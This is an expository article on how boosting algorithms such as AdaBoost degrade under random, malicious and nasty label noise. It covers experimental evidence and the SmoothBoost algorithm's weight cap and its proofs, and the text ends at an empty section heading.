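# Boosting algorithms under malicious noise and smooth boosting

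## Boosting and corrupted training data: the background

Boosting is a family of machine-learning methods that build one accurate classifier out of many barely accurate ones. A typical boosting algorithm trains a simple classifier, gives more weight to the training examples it gets wrong, and trains another on the reweighted data. It repeats this for some number of rounds, then combines all the classifiers by vote. This works very well on clean data, but less well when some labels are wrong or someone has deliberately planted bad examples. When a good classifier predicts the correct label for a mislabeled example, the algorithm counts the prediction as an error and raises the example's weight, so later classifiers train more and more on the bad data. Since the 1990s, learning theorists have studied how much corruption boosting can tolerate and which changes to the weighting help.

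### Learning from labelled examples

Most of the theory uses the probably approximately correct (PAC) learning model, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. An unknown target rule c gives every point x a label, +1 or −1. The rule belongs to a known class, such as all straight-line boundaries in the plane. The learning algorithm receives a sample of m pairs (x, c(x)), with each x drawn independently from a fixed but unknown distribution, and must use them to produce a classifier h. The error of h is the probability that it mislabels a new point from the same distribution.

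The target error ε is the error that the user will accept. The failure probability δ allows for unlucky samples, such as a sample of emails with no spam, from which no algorithm could learn much about spam. An algorithm PAC learns a class if, for every target rule in the class and every distribution of points, its classifier has error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, at least 99% of samples lead to a classifier that mislabels at most 5% of fresh points.

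This standard is demanding because the algorithm must meet it under every distribution. Boosting depends on this requirement because the algorithm must also work on the artificial distributions that a booster creates by reweighting the data.

### Weak learners and boosters

Schapire (2002), in *The Boosting Approach to Machine Learning*, introduces boosting with the example of a spam filter. An accurate filter is hard to write, but it is easy to find a rough rule of thumb, such as labeling an email spam if it contains the phrase "buy now". Suppose five of ten emails are spam, and the phrase occurs in two of the spam emails and in none of the others. If the rule treats every email without the phrase as legitimate, it classifies seven of the ten correctly.

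A weak learner is an algorithm that finds such rules for any weighting of the data. It takes the m examples together with weights D(1), …, D(m), which are non-negative and add up to 1, and returns a classifier h whose weighted error satisfies

Σ D(j) over all j with h(xⱼ) ≠ yⱼ ≤ 1/2 − γ.

The number γ > 0 is the advantage. It measures how much h improves on a coin flip, which has expected error 1/2 under any weights. Some weak learners return a number between −1 and +1 instead of a label. For these, Servedio (2003), in *Smooth Boosting and Learning with Malicious Noise*, puts ½ Σ D(j)·|h(xⱼ) − yⱼ| on the left-hand side, which equals the weighted error when h outputs only −1 or +1.

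With equal weights, the "buy now" rule has error 0.3 and so an advantage of 0.2. Suppose we raise the weight of each of the three missed spam emails from 1/10 to 1/6 and lower each of the other seven to 1/14. The three missed emails now hold half the total weight, so the rule's weighted error is exactly 1/2 and its advantage is 0. A weak learner run on these weights cannot return the same rule and has to find a different one, perhaps based on the three missed emails all having come from unknown senders.

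A booster calls the weak learner on a sequence of T such weightings, one per round, and combines the resulting rules into a single accurate classifier. Its designer must choose how to set the weights in each round and how to combine the rules at the end. The usual choices, which Schapire also recommends, are to put the most weight on the examples that earlier rules misclassified most often and to take a weighted majority vote.

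In the late 1980s, Michael Kearns and Valiant asked whether this could work in general. They had some reason to expect that it couldn't, because they had shown that if the points always come from the uniform distribution, there is a class of rules that an algorithm can learn weakly but not strongly. Kearns had also argued convincingly against the obvious approach, which is to run the weak learner many times and take a majority vote. *The Strength of Weak Learnability* (Schapire, 1990) proved that weak and strong learnability are equivalent if the weak learner has to work for every distribution, so an algorithm that is right on, say, 51% of the points is enough. Yoav Freund soon found a much more efficient booster and published it in full in 1995. AdaBoost, published by Freund and Schapire in 1997, removed many of the practical difficulties and became the standard method.

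Quinlan reported in a 1996 talk that boosted trees did poorly when many labels were wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees* (Dietterich, 1999) tested this by adding random label errors to nine data sets. It compared boosting with bagging, which trains each tree on a random resample of the data and does not give misclassified examples more weight. With no added noise, boosting beat bagging on five data sets and tied on four. With 20% of labels wrong, boosting lost to bagging on six data sets and tied on three, and it did worse than a single tree on six. Freund and Schapire (1999), in *A Short Introduction to Boosting*, also warned that boosting seemed especially susceptible to noise.

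### Three kinds of noise

Dietterich's wrong labels were random, whereas an adversary would choose them more carefully. Theorists use different models for these two situations, which differ in who picks the examples to corrupt and how those examples can be corrupted.

This example again uses ten emails, now described only by the number of links in them, from one to ten. The true rule is that an email with six or more links is spam (+) and any other is legitimate (−). The noise rate is η = 0.2, so on average two of the ten examples are corrupted. The table shows the labels a learning algorithm would receive in one possible run of each model.

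| Links in the email | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | − | − | − | − | − | + | + | + | + | + |
| Random classification noise | − | − | + | − | − | + | + | + | − | + |
| Malicious noise | − | − | none | − | − | +, −, − | + | + | none | + |
| Nasty noise | − | − | − | − | − | − | − | + | + | + |

**Random classification noise**, a model due to Dana Angluin and Philip Laird, has no adversary. It flips each label independently with probability η and leaves the points unchanged. Here, chance flipped the labels of the emails with three and nine links. The true cut-off of six now makes two mistakes on the sample, but every other cut-off makes more, so an algorithm that looks for the best fit still finds it. This noise is fairly benign. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites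 well-known results by which many efficient algorithms can reach any desired accuracy, as long as the noise rate stays some fixed distance below 1/2, where each label would be a fair coin flip and carry no information.

Valiant introduced **malicious noise** in 1985. Each example is still selected at random, independently with probability η, but an adversary then replaces each selected example with any point and any label. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li give this adversary unlimited computing power. It knows the target rule, the distribution of points and the current internal state of the learning algorithm, but not the future random draws. It has no control over the clean examples. Suppose the emails with three and nine links are again selected. The adversary replaces both with copies of a six-link email labelled "legitimate". The true cut-off now makes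 two mistakes on the sample and a cut-off of seven makes only one, so the rule that best fits the sample is wrong. In a stronger version of the model, the adversary sees the whole sample, including which positions it may corrupt, before choosing any replacements. Servedio notes that the guarantees for smooth boosting hold in that version too.

**Nasty noise** also lets the adversary choose which examples to corrupt. *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 1999) defines an adversary that knows the target rule, the distribution and the learning algorithm, sees the complete sample, and then replaces whichever examples it likes. The only restriction is that the number of examples replaced must follow the same binomial distribution as the number of heads in m tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability η. In the table, the adversary has replaced the spam emails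 with six and seven links with copies that carry the opposite label, so a cut-off of eight now fits the sample perfectly. Under malicious noise, the clean copy of the six-link email was still in the sample, and the contradictory labels were a sign of tampering. Nasty noise can remove that sign because the adversary can replace the clean copy.

How much more powerful nasty noise is than malicious noise depends on the setting. Blanc and colleagues proved that if an efficient algorithm reaches error ε under malicious noise at rate η for every distribution of points, then some efficient algorithm reaches error of about ε(1 − η) + η under nasty noise at the same rate. For algorithms that only have to handle one fixed distribution, the gap between the malicious and nasty noise rates they can tolerate can be arbitrarily large, given a standard cryptographic assumption. Boosting belongs to the first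 setting, so a guarantee against malicious noise also gives some protection against nasty noise, with roughly η in extra error.

Even when the training data is corrupted, the classifier must still have error at most ε on fresh, clean points with their true labels.

### A limit on every algorithm

Kearns and Li proved that for many classes of rules, no algorithm can reach error ε once the malicious noise rate is ε/(1 + ε) or more, however long it runs and however many examples it receives. For these classes, 90% accuracy therefore requires a noise rate below about 9%.

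The Kearns–Li limit applies only to algorithms that output a fixed rule, one that always gives the same point the same label. A randomized rule, which may choose its label by chance, can do better. At noise rate η, the limit means that a fixed rule can have error no lower than about η/(1 − η). *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) gives an algorithm whose randomized rules have error arbitrarily close to half of that, which is the best possible. This raises the highest noise rate at which 90% accuracy is possible from about 9% to about 17%. Under nasty noise, if the algorithm has to work for every distribution, the best possible error is 2η for fixed rules and 1.5η for randomized ones. The Kearns–Li limit still applies to boosters that output a majority vote, because a majority vote is a fixed rule.

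### Smooth distributions

To tolerate malicious noise at or near the Kearns–Li limit, a booster has to keep corrupted examples from getting too much of the total weight. The simplest way is to cap the weight of each example.

For a number κ between 0 and 1, a weighting of m examples is a smooth distribution if no example weighs more than 1/(κm). This cap is 1/κ times the equal share, 1/m. At κ = 1 all weights must be equal, and at κ = 0.1 an example may weigh up to ten times the equal share. Because the weights add up to 1, a smooth distribution gives positive weight to at least κm examples. In the reweighted spam example above, the largest weight among the ten examples is 1/6, so the distribution is smooth for κ = 0.6.

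Now suppose that a fraction η of the sample is corrupted. That makes ηm examples, and none of them weighs more than 1/(κm), so

total weight of the corrupted examples ≤ ηm · 1/(κm) = η/κ.

The argument only counts corrupted examples, so the bound holds regardless of who picked them or what the adversary knew, and it covers all three kinds of noise. The definitions make η a probability, not an exact fraction of the sample, but the two are close in a large sample, and a proof can allow for the difference. Servedio, for example, allows for twice the expected number of corrupted examples.

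For the ten emails with two corrupted, κ = 0.6 limits the corrupted emails to at most a third of the total weight. At κ = 0.2 the bound is useless, because it allows them to carry all of the weight. Without a cap, corrupted examples do gain large shares in practice. In one data set, Dietterich corrupted 560 of the 2,800 training examples and tracked the weights AdaBoost gave them. Their share quickly settled at about half of the total, so on average each carried 2.5 times the weight it would have had under equal weighting. A cap with κ = 0.8 would have limited their share to at most a quarter.

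The bound matters because a weak learner can often tolerate a little noise. In an example of Servedio's, the weak learner keeps a useful advantage as long as no more than 10% of its data is bad, and the training sample has 1% malicious noise. If the booster lets single examples weigh as much as 20/m, the noise may reach 20% in some round, and the weak learner's guarantee would no longer hold. With a cap of 10/m (κ = 0.1), the noise never exceeds 10%. In general, boosting is safe when η/κ is no larger than the noise rate that the weak learner tolerates. A smooth booster gives its weak learner only smooth distributions. The best-known example is SmoothBoost, which Servedio designed for this purpose.

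Setting κ close to 1 keeps the corrupted share close to η, but it prevents the booster from reaching low error. Any set of at most (1/2 − γ)κm examples has weight at most 1/2 − γ under every smooth distribution, so a weak learner can misclassify the whole set in every round and still have advantage γ. The majority vote then misclassifies the set too. When γ is small, κ can therefore be at most about twice the target training error, and each reduction in κ loosens the bound η/κ.

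## AdaBoost: how corrupted examples gain weight

AdaBoost does not cap the weight of an example. If the error rates of its classifiers stay constant, the weight of an example that they all misclassify is multiplied by the same factor in every round, so it grows exponentially. This reweighting is hard to remove because it also produces AdaBoost's guarantee of low training error.

### The algorithm and its error bound

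AdaBoost takes m labeled examples (xⱼ, yⱼ), a weak learner and a number of rounds T. It starts with equal weights, D₁(j) = 1/m, and repeats four steps for t = 1, …, T:

1. Run the weak learner on the weights Dₜ to get a classifier hₜ.
2. Add up the weight of the examples that hₜ misses. This is the weighted error qₜ = 1/2 − γₜ.
3. Give hₜ the vote weight αₜ = ½ ln((1 − qₜ)/qₜ).
4. Multiply the weight of every missed example by 1/(2qₜ) and the weight of every other example by 1/(2(1 − qₜ)).

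The final classifier outputs the sign of F(x) = Σ αₜhₜ(x). A classifier with weighted error 0.1 gets a vote weight of 1.10, one with error 0.4 gets 0.20, and one with error 0.5, equivalent to guessing by coin flip, gets 0. After step 4, the examples that hₜ misclassified hold exactly half the total weight, as in the reweighted spam example.

The formulas come from a minimization. Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, describe AdaBoost as a procedure that reduces the sum of e^(−margin) over the training examples, one vote weight at a time. The margin here is yⱼF(xⱼ), and each example's weight is proportional to its term in the sum. If AdaBoost adds hₜ to the vote with weight α, the sum changes by the factor

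(1 − qₜ)e^(−α) + qₜe^α.

This factor is smallest at the αₜ of step 3, where it equals 2√(qₜ(1 − qₜ)) = √(1 − 4γₜ²).

The error bound takes two more lines. Before the first round F is 0 everywhere, so the average of e^(−margin) is 1, and after T rounds it is the product of the T factors. Every training example that the final vote gets wrong has a margin of 0 or less and contributes at least 1 to the sum. Therefore

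training error ≤ Π √(1 − 4γₜ²) ≤ exp(−2Σγₜ²).

With 1,000 examples and an advantage of at least 0.1 in every round, the bound falls below 1/1,000 after 346 rounds, so the vote makes no training mistakes. In general, AdaBoost needs on the order of (log m)/γ² rounds.

The proof assumes only that the weak learner keeps finding classifiers with an advantage on the weights AdaBoost gives it. It does not distinguish clean examples from corrupted ones, and "training error" means disagreement with the labels as received. If the training error on a corrupted sample is zero, the vote therefore reproduces every wrong label.

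### One percent of the sample

Suppose the weighted error is 0.4 in every round. The weight of each misclassified example is then multiplied by 1/(2 · 0.4) = 1.25, and the weight of each correctly classified one is divided by 1.2. Suppose also that 1% of the sample is corrupted and that every classifier misclassifies all of it. The table shows how much of the weight the corrupted examples hold after different numbers of rounds, and how much of the clean weight the next classifier can misclassify while keeping its total error at 0.4.

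| Rounds completed | Corrupted share of the weight | Share of the clean weight the next classifier can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 39% |
| 5 | 3% | 38% |
| 10 | 9% | 34% |
| 15 | 28% | 16% |
| 16 | 36% | 7% |
| 17 | 44% | impossible |

For the first ten rounds or so, the corruption hardly matters. The weak learner's task then gets harder quickly. After round 17, a classifier that misses all the corrupted examples has an error of at least 0.44, so the weak learner must start fitting them to get back to 0.4. By then, each corrupted example weighs nearly 1,000 times as much as a clean example that every classifier got right. The error bound has fallen only to exp(−0.34), or 71%, so most of the needed reduction remains.

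Assuming that the error stays at 0.4 is optimistic, because the weak learner must then do better and better on the clean data as the corrupted examples gain weight. If it instead always misclassifies 40% of the clean weight and all of the corrupted examples, it loses its advantage over random guessing once the corrupted examples hold one sixth of the total weight.

### What an adversary adds to random error

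An example with a randomly flipped label usually gains weight more slowly than this. If the classifiers' mistakes are spread evenly over the points, they get each point's true label wrong in about 40% of rounds, and in those rounds they agree with the flipped label. Over 17 rounds, they disagree with the flipped label about ten times and agree about seven times, which multiplies the example's weight by 2.6. If all 17 classifiers disagree with the flipped label, the weight grows by a factor of 44. An adversary can arrange this by putting wrong labels on easy points, which any sensible simple classifier gets right.

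The adversary can also copy a point from the clean sample and give the copy the opposite label. Whatever the score F at that point, the two examples together contribute e^F + e^(−F), which is at least 2, to AdaBoost's sum. As the rest of the sum shrinks, their share of the weight grows. If 1% of the sample consists of such copies, the contradictory pairs make up 2% of the examples. With a weighted error of 0.4 in every round, the pairs hold at least 15% of the weight after 100 rounds. After 192 rounds they would have to hold more than 100% of the weight, so the weak learner cannot maintain that error for that long.

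Extreme points do a different kind of damage, which depends on the weak learner and which random label flips can't cause. Of the ten emails with one to ten links, those with six or more are spam. A weak learner that assigns each email to the class with the nearer average number of links makes no mistakes on the clean data, where the averages are 3 and 8. If the adversary replaces the three-link email with one that has 1,000 links and the label "legitimate", the average for legitimate email jumps to 202.4, and the classifier labels all nine real emails as spam. Its error on the sample is still only 0.4, because it classifies the planted email correctly.

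### Two separate harms

The first harm is that the weak learner's guarantee no longer holds. If the weak learner tolerates up to 10% bad data, as in Servedio's example, this happens in round 11 of the calculation above, when the corrupted share passes 10%. From then on, the weak learner may return classifiers with no advantage, and the error bound stops improving.

The second harm can occur even when the weak learner meets all the theory's requirements. In round 18 of the example, a classifier could fit all the corrupted examples, misclassify 72% of the clean examples by weight, and still have a weighted error of 0.4. AdaBoost would give it a vote weight of 0.20, the same as a useful classifier from round 1. The training-error bound keeps falling as expected, while the vote gets worse on clean points that already had small margins.

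Removing the emphasis on mistakes altogether can make a booster fail even on clean data. *The perils of being unhinged* (Long and Servedio, 2021) examines a booster that minimizes the sum of 1 − margin, which gives every example the same weight however badly the vote misclassifies it. Random label flips do not change which classifier minimizes this loss, if the voting weights have bounded length. But the weak learner can return the same classifier in every round, and on one clean, perfectly separable data set the minimizer is wrong half the time. AdaBoost's ability to boost depends on giving misclassified examples more weight, so a noise-tolerant booster of this kind has to limit that emphasis but keep some of it, as smooth boosters do by capping the weights.

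### Dietterich's experiments

Dietterich's comparison, published in *Machine Learning* in 2000, is the classic evidence that this happens in practice. It used C4.5, a standard decision-tree program, in four ways: alone, with AdaBoost, with bagging, and with randomization, which chooses each split at random from the 20 best candidates. The bagged and randomized ensembles had 200 trees each, and the boosted ones had at most 100. On 33 data sets without added noise, AdaBoost beat bagging on eight, lost on one and tied on 24.

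Dietterich tested the effect of noise on nine data sets where the ensemble methods had already performed differently, giving 5%, 10% or 20% of the examples a random wrong label. The table gives AdaBoost's wins, losses and ties.

| Wrong labels | Against bagging | Against randomization | Against a single tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5–0–4 | 6–1–2 | 6–0–3 |
| 5% | 1–5–3 | 2–3–4 | 3–3–3 |
| 10% | 1–6–2 | 1–5–3 | 2–3–4 |
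| 20% | 0–6–3 | 0–5–4 | 3–6–0 |

Mislabeling five percent of the examples was enough to reverse the ranking of AdaBoost and bagging. Dietterich's significance test finds differences somewhat too often, so the counts are rough, but the trend is clear.

On the data set where the corrupted fifth of the examples took half of AdaBoost's weight, the individual boosted trees had errors clustered around 45%, close to guessing. Dietterich had corrupted the data before splitting off the test sets, so even a perfect tree would have shown an error of about 20%. This is direct evidence of the first harm, that the weak learner no longer has much of an advantage over guessing.

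It is less certain why bagging still performed well with noisy labels. Dietterich hypothesized that its resampling helps, but said this needed further testing. Each resample leaves out 36.8% of the examples on average, so many trees never see a given wrong label. Randomization, which trains every tree on all the data, did somewhat worse than bagging in the noisy tests.

### Recent experiments with flipped labels

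Most boosted trees in use today come from gradient boosting, which fits each new tree to the gradient of a loss function. Examples have no explicit weights, but the size of an example's gradient acts much like one. With the common logistic loss, each example's gradient is bounded, unlike AdaBoost's exponential terms. But the gradients of well-classified examples shrink toward zero, so mislabeled examples can still come to dominate the fit.

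In *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees*, Mazuelas and Álvarez (2025) compared random label flips with targeted ones. They trained nine boosters at default settings on eight small data sets of 540 to 1,055 examples, with 100 random splits into training and test data. For the targeted attack, they first trained a reference classifier on clean labels with LogitBoost, a booster that uses the logistic loss. They then flipped the labels of the training examples that it classified with the largest margins. Wrong labels on these easy points should do the most harm. The table shows the rise in each method's average error, in percentage points, and its average rank among the nine on clean data.

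| Method | Rank on clean data | Random, 10% | Random, 20% | Targeted, 10% | Targeted, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 2.4 | 3.9 | 8.8 | 8.1 | 16.4 |
| LogitBoost | 3.6 | 3.3 | 7.5 | 6.9 | 16.7 |
| XGBoost, quadratic loss | 6.0 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 9.4 |
| RMBoost | 3.3 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 10.8 |

RMBoost, the authors' own method, minimizes the worst-case error over all distributions that resemble the training data and keeps every margin within fixed limits. XGBoost is a widely used gradient-boosting library.

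For AdaBoost, letting an adversary choose which labels to flip did about as much damage as doubling the noise rate. On the "Diabetes" data set, its error was 27% with clean labels, 34% with a fifth of the labels flipped at random, and 46% with a fifth flipped by the adversary. LogitBoost's gentler loss helped only a little, and not at all against the heaviest attack. The quadratic loss was much more robust but less accurate on clean data, with 22% error on "Credit" compared with AdaBoost's 14%.

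A second test used 5,000 training examples from each of three large data sets. AdaBoost lost only two to four points when 20% of the labels were flipped at random, but 16 to 19 when an adversary chose which 20% to flip. The data sets differ from those in the first test, so sample size may not fully explain these results, but more data should help more against random flips. Random flips leave the correct label in the majority everywhere, and more data makes that majority easier to find. The adversary flips every label in the regions it attacks, so more data there only adds more wrong labels. That would mislead any learning algorithm, and RMBoost's loss of nearly 11 points on the small data sets suggests that not all of AdaBoost's loss under attack comes from its weighting.

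This adversary could change only labels. Malicious noise also allows planted points, so the experiment probably understates what a stronger attacker could do.

In most other recent results, boosted trees also lose accuracy, but comparisons with other methods vary. *TabICLv2* (2026) replaced up to half the training labels in six data sets with random ones, and tree-based methods tended to degrade more than its own pretrained model for tables. In *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, Bhargava and Stamp (2025) randomly flipped labels in a set of 8,054 malware samples. A basic gradient-boosting machine held up well, but XGBoost and another library, LightGBM, did not, and a random forest, which uses bagging, did worst. By contrast, in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), a random forest lost at most 0.75 points of accuracy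 on handwritten digits with up to 20% of labels flipped. Dietterich's ranking of bagging over boosting is a reasonable default for noisy labels, but it doesn't always hold.

In *ITBoost*, Su, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to identify wrong labels from the history of each example's errors. Their booster records whether the vote was too high or too low on an example in each round, and reduces the example's weight if that record looks erratic. When they added increasing noise to one data set, standard boosters steadily lost accuracy, while ITBoost stayed accurate. But an example that the vote gets wrong in the same direction every time has a regular record, so ITBoost doesn't reduce its weight. Su, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that without clean reference data or other outside help, their approach can't tell structured, adversarial corruption from examples that are merely hard.

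### Early stopping and shrinkage

If corrupted examples need many rounds to dominate training, stopping sooner should help. Eisenbürger, Otten and colleagues (2024) tested this with XGBoost in *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise*. They mislabeled 10% of the training examples in a data set of bean varieties and tracked the model's predictions for those examples over 100 rounds. At first the model mostly predicted their true labels. It predicted the wrong labels as often as the true ones after about 95 rounds when the wrong labels were spread evenly over the other classes, and after about 60 when each class had one fixed wrong label. With 30% noise, accuracy on clean test data fell as training went on, so stopping early preserves accuracy.

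The paper also concludes that early stopping is not enough by itself, but its evidence for this is mixed. On a large forest-cover data set with 30% noise, removing or relabeling suspicious examples reduced the log loss, a measure that penalizes confident mistakes, but lowered accuracy from 76.9% with early stopping alone to between 72.6% and 74.6%. On a small breast-cancer data set, removal raised accuracy from 90.4% to as much as 93.0%. Each figure comes from a single run.

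All of this concerns random label flips, where the model had time to learn the true labels first because the wrong ones formed no simple pattern. An adversary could choose wrong labels that do form one. Dietterich's corrupted examples also reached half the total weight within a small part of AdaBoost's 100 rounds, which leaves little time to stop. Long and Servedio's 2010 paper proves that for some data sets early stopping cannot protect AdaBoost even from random flips.

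There is less evidence on shrinkage, which multiplies each new classifier's vote by a constant below 1 (the learning rate) so that no single round changes the weights or gradients much. Eisenbürger and colleagues found XGBoost's default rate of 0.3 the most effective in their set-up, which doesn't support stronger shrinkage but is hardly a test of it. Mazuelas and Álvarez left every method at its defaults. The gap that Bhargava and Stamp found between the basic gradient-boosting machine and the two newer libraries may be partly due to learning rates, but the three programs differ in too many other ways to tell. These experiments support using early stopping against random label errors, but they don't establish that shrinkage protects against them.

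## SmoothBoost: a booster with a cap on every weight

In Servedio's illustration, 1% of the m training examples are corrupted, and the weak learner tolerates up to 10% of the weight being on corrupted examples. The booster must therefore keep every weight at or below 10/m. With a cap of 11/m, the m/100 corrupted examples could hold 11% of the total weight.

Servedio presented SmoothBoost in 2001 and published the full version in 2003. The algorithm keeps every weight under a cap the user chooses and still reduces the training error to a chosen level. Russell Impagliazzo's earlier construction and the booster MadaBoost have similar caps, but their analyses, unlike SmoothBoost's, do not guarantee a margin.

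### The algorithm

SmoothBoost takes a sample, a weak learner and three parameters. The parameter κ sets both the cap and the training error that the user will accept, γ is the weak learner's advantage, and θ is the margin that the final vote should reach on most examples. Servedio's main analysis uses θ = γ/(2 + γ), slightly less than half of γ.

For each example j, the algorithm keeps a running score N(j), which starts at 0, and a raw weight M(j), which starts at 1. Let |Mₜ| be the sum of the raw weights in round t. Each round has five steps:

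1. If |Mₜ| is less than κm, stop.
2. Divide the raw weights by their sum to get a distribution, Dₜ(j) = Mₜ(j)/|Mₜ|.
3. Run the weak learner on Dₜ to get a classifier hₜ with outputs between −1 and +1.
4. Update every score: Nₜ(j) = Nₜ₋₁(j) + yⱼhₜ(xⱼ) − θ.
5. Set the next raw weight Mₜ₊₁(j) to 1 if Nₜ(j) is negative, and to (1 − γ)^(Nₜ(j)/2) otherwise.

If the algorithm stops after T rounds, it averages the classifiers, f(x) = (1/T) Σ hₜ(x), and outputs the sign of f.

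The score measures how far an example is ahead of the margin θ. If hₜ outputs only labels, a correct prediction raises the score by 1 − θ and a wrong one lowers it by 1 + θ. An example's raw weight is 1 when its score is negative, however low the score, and falls as the score rises above zero.

SmoothBoost gives every classifier an equal vote, whereas AdaBoost gives more accurate ones a larger vote. Izdebski and de Wolf (2020) point out in *Improved Quantum Boosting* that SmoothBoost therefore never has to compute a classifier's error. Unlike AdaBoost, however, it needs the value of γ in advance. If γ is unknown, they suggest trying smaller and smaller guesses until the final vote has a low training error.

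### A clean and a corrupted example

The table shows two examples over five rounds with γ = 0.1, so θ is about 0.048. The classifiers get the clean example right in every round except the third. The corrupted example is an easy point with the wrong label, and every classifier disagrees with that label.

| Round | Clean example | Its score | Its next raw weight | Corrupted example's score | Its next raw weight |
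|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.95 | 0.951 | −1.05 | 1 |
| 2 | right | 1.90 | 0.905 | −2.10 | 1 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.86 | 0.956 | −3.14 | 1 |
| 4 | right | 1.81 | 0.909 | −4.19 | 1 |
| 5 | right | 2.76 | 0.865 | −5.24 | 1 |

After five rounds, the corrupted example weighs 1.16 times as much as the clean one. With the same pattern of mistakes and a weighted error of 0.4 in every round, AdaBoost would give it about five times the clean example's weight.

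The corrupted example's raw weight never rises, so its share of the total grows only because other examples lose weight. The score has no lower limit, though, and can fall far below zero. After 100 wrong predictions in a row, it takes 110 correct ones to bring the score back to zero, and the example starts to lose weight only after that.

### Why no example exceeds the cap

No step of the algorithm trims a weight that has grown too large. The cap follows from two facts. A raw weight is never more than 1, and the algorithm runs the weak learner only if the raw weights add up to at least κm. So in every round

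Dₜ(j) = Mₜ(j)/|Mₜ| ≤ 1/(κm).

With 1,000 examples and κ = 0.1, an example whose raw weight stays at 1 starts with 1/1,000 of the total weight. Its share rises to 1/500 when the sum of the raw weights falls to 500. The share can never exceed 1/100, because SmoothBoost stops once the sum is below 100.

The protection therefore depends on the stopping rule as well as the gentle reweighting. In the earlier example, 1% of the sample is corrupted, and every classifier misses all the corrupted examples and has a weighted error of 0.4. Under AdaBoost, the corrupted examples' share of the weight reached 44% after 17 rounds. Under SmoothBoost with γ = 0.1, if the other mistakes fall evenly on the clean examples, the share is about 1.2% after 17 rounds, 2.4% after 100 and 7% after 200. With κ = 0.1, SmoothBoost stops after about 230 rounds, just as the share reaches 10%.

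With κ = 0.01, SmoothBoost would not stop there. The raw weights of the corrupted examples alone add up to 0.01m, so the total cannot fall below κm while the classifiers keep misclassifying them. After about 300 rounds the corrupted examples would hold 40% of the weight, a point AdaBoost reaches sooner, and from then on no classifier could misclassify them all and keep its error at 0.4.

A cap of 10% also limits the other harm that corrupted examples did to AdaBoost. A classifier could fit the corrupted examples, do worse than guessing on the clean ones and still count as useful. Suppose a classifier fits every corrupted example and has a weighted error of 0.4. If the corrupted examples hold at most 10% of the weight, its weighted error on the clean examples is at most 0.4/0.9, or about 44%. In general, a classifier with advantage γ on the weighted sample also beats guessing on the clean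 part if the corrupted share of the weight is below 2γ.

### What the final vote gets right

The margin of the final vote on example j is yⱼf(xⱼ), which lies between −1 and +1 because f is an average. When SmoothBoost stops, fewer than κm examples have a margin of θ or less.

The proof takes a few lines. Adding up the score updates over all T rounds gives

N_T(j) = T · (yⱼf(xⱼ) − θ).

If an example's margin is θ or less, its final score is zero or negative and its raw weight is 1. Together, k such examples contribute k to the sum of the raw weights. The algorithm stopped because that sum was below κm, so k is also below κm.

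With γ = 0.1 and classifiers that output only labels, a margin above θ means that more than 52.4% of the classifiers were right. The vote therefore misclassifies less than a fraction κ of the sample. Like AdaBoost's bound, this one counts errors against the labels as received. In Servedio's illustration, where κ = 0.1, the vote misclassifies fewer than 10% of the examples. Even if all of those are clean, the error on the clean examples is at most about 10.1%.

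Requiring a margin above θ, rather than just a correct vote, helps on fresh data. A vote among more classifiers can fit more patterns, including accidental ones, so the number of classifiers usually affects how well the vote generalizes. But when Servedio applies SmoothBoost to linear rules, the bound on the error on fresh data depends on the margin and the sample size, not on the number of rounds.

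### Why the algorithm stops

Neither proof so far shows that the sum of the raw weights ever falls below κm. Servedio proves that it does, and that with θ = γ/(2 + γ) the number of rounds satisfies

T < 2/(κγ²√(1 − γ)),

provided that every classifier has advantage at least γ on the weights it was trained on.

The proof bounds one quantity from below and from above. Multiply each example's raw weight by its success in that round, yⱼhₜ(xⱼ), and add up the products over all examples and rounds:

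S = Σₜ Σⱼ Mₜ(j) · yⱼhₜ(xⱼ).

The lower bound comes from the weak learner. An advantage of γ means that the weighted average of yⱼhₜ(xⱼ) is at least 2γ. Each round therefore adds at least 2γ|Mₜ| to S, so S ≥ 2γ Σ|Mₜ|.

The upper bound is

S < 2m/(γ√(1 − γ)) + γ Σ|Mₜ|.

Together, the two bounds give γ Σ|Mₜ| < 2m/(γ√(1 − γ)). Since |Mₜ| is at least κm in every round before the algorithm stops, the left side is at least γκmT, and dividing by γκm gives the limit on T.

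Most of the proof concerns the upper bound, which holds because an example loses weight as the classifiers succeed on it, so each further success counts for less. For a single example, the success in round t equals the change in its score plus θ. Multiplying by the raw weight Mₜ and summing over rounds gives θ ΣMₜ plus the sum of each change in score times the raw weight in that round.

A plot of the score is a line that starts at zero and goes up or down in each round. Servedio cuts the line into short segments and pairs rising segments with falling ones that cover the same heights, until no more pairs are possible. If the score climbs from 0 to 3, drops to 1 and climbs again to 4, the drop from 3 to 1 cancels one of the two climbs between those heights. The unpaired segments all rise, and together they cover each height from 0 to 4 exactly once.

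In each pair, the rise adds to the sum and the fall subtracts from it. They would cancel exactly if the example had the same raw weight both times, but the weights can differ a little because each depends on the score at the start of its round. In the cases that matter, the score at the start of the falling round is at most 2 higher than at the start of the rising round. The weight formula then makes the weight during the fall at least 1 − γ times the weight during the rise, so at most a fraction γ of the rise is left over. A score can also fall by up to 1 + θ per round but rise by only up to 1 − θ. With both effects included and θ = γ/(2 + γ), the pairs add at most (γ − θ) ΣMₜ in total. Adding back the θ terms gives a bound of γ ΣMₜ for this example.

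The unpaired segments either all rise or all fall. If the example's final score is negative, they fall and only reduce the sum. If the score is positive, they pass through each height once, and the raw weight shrinks by a constant factor for each unit of height. Their total is therefore less than 2/(γ√(1 − γ)), however long the algorithm runs. With γ = 0.1, this bound is about 21 per example. Summing over all m examples completes the upper bound.

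### The cost in rounds

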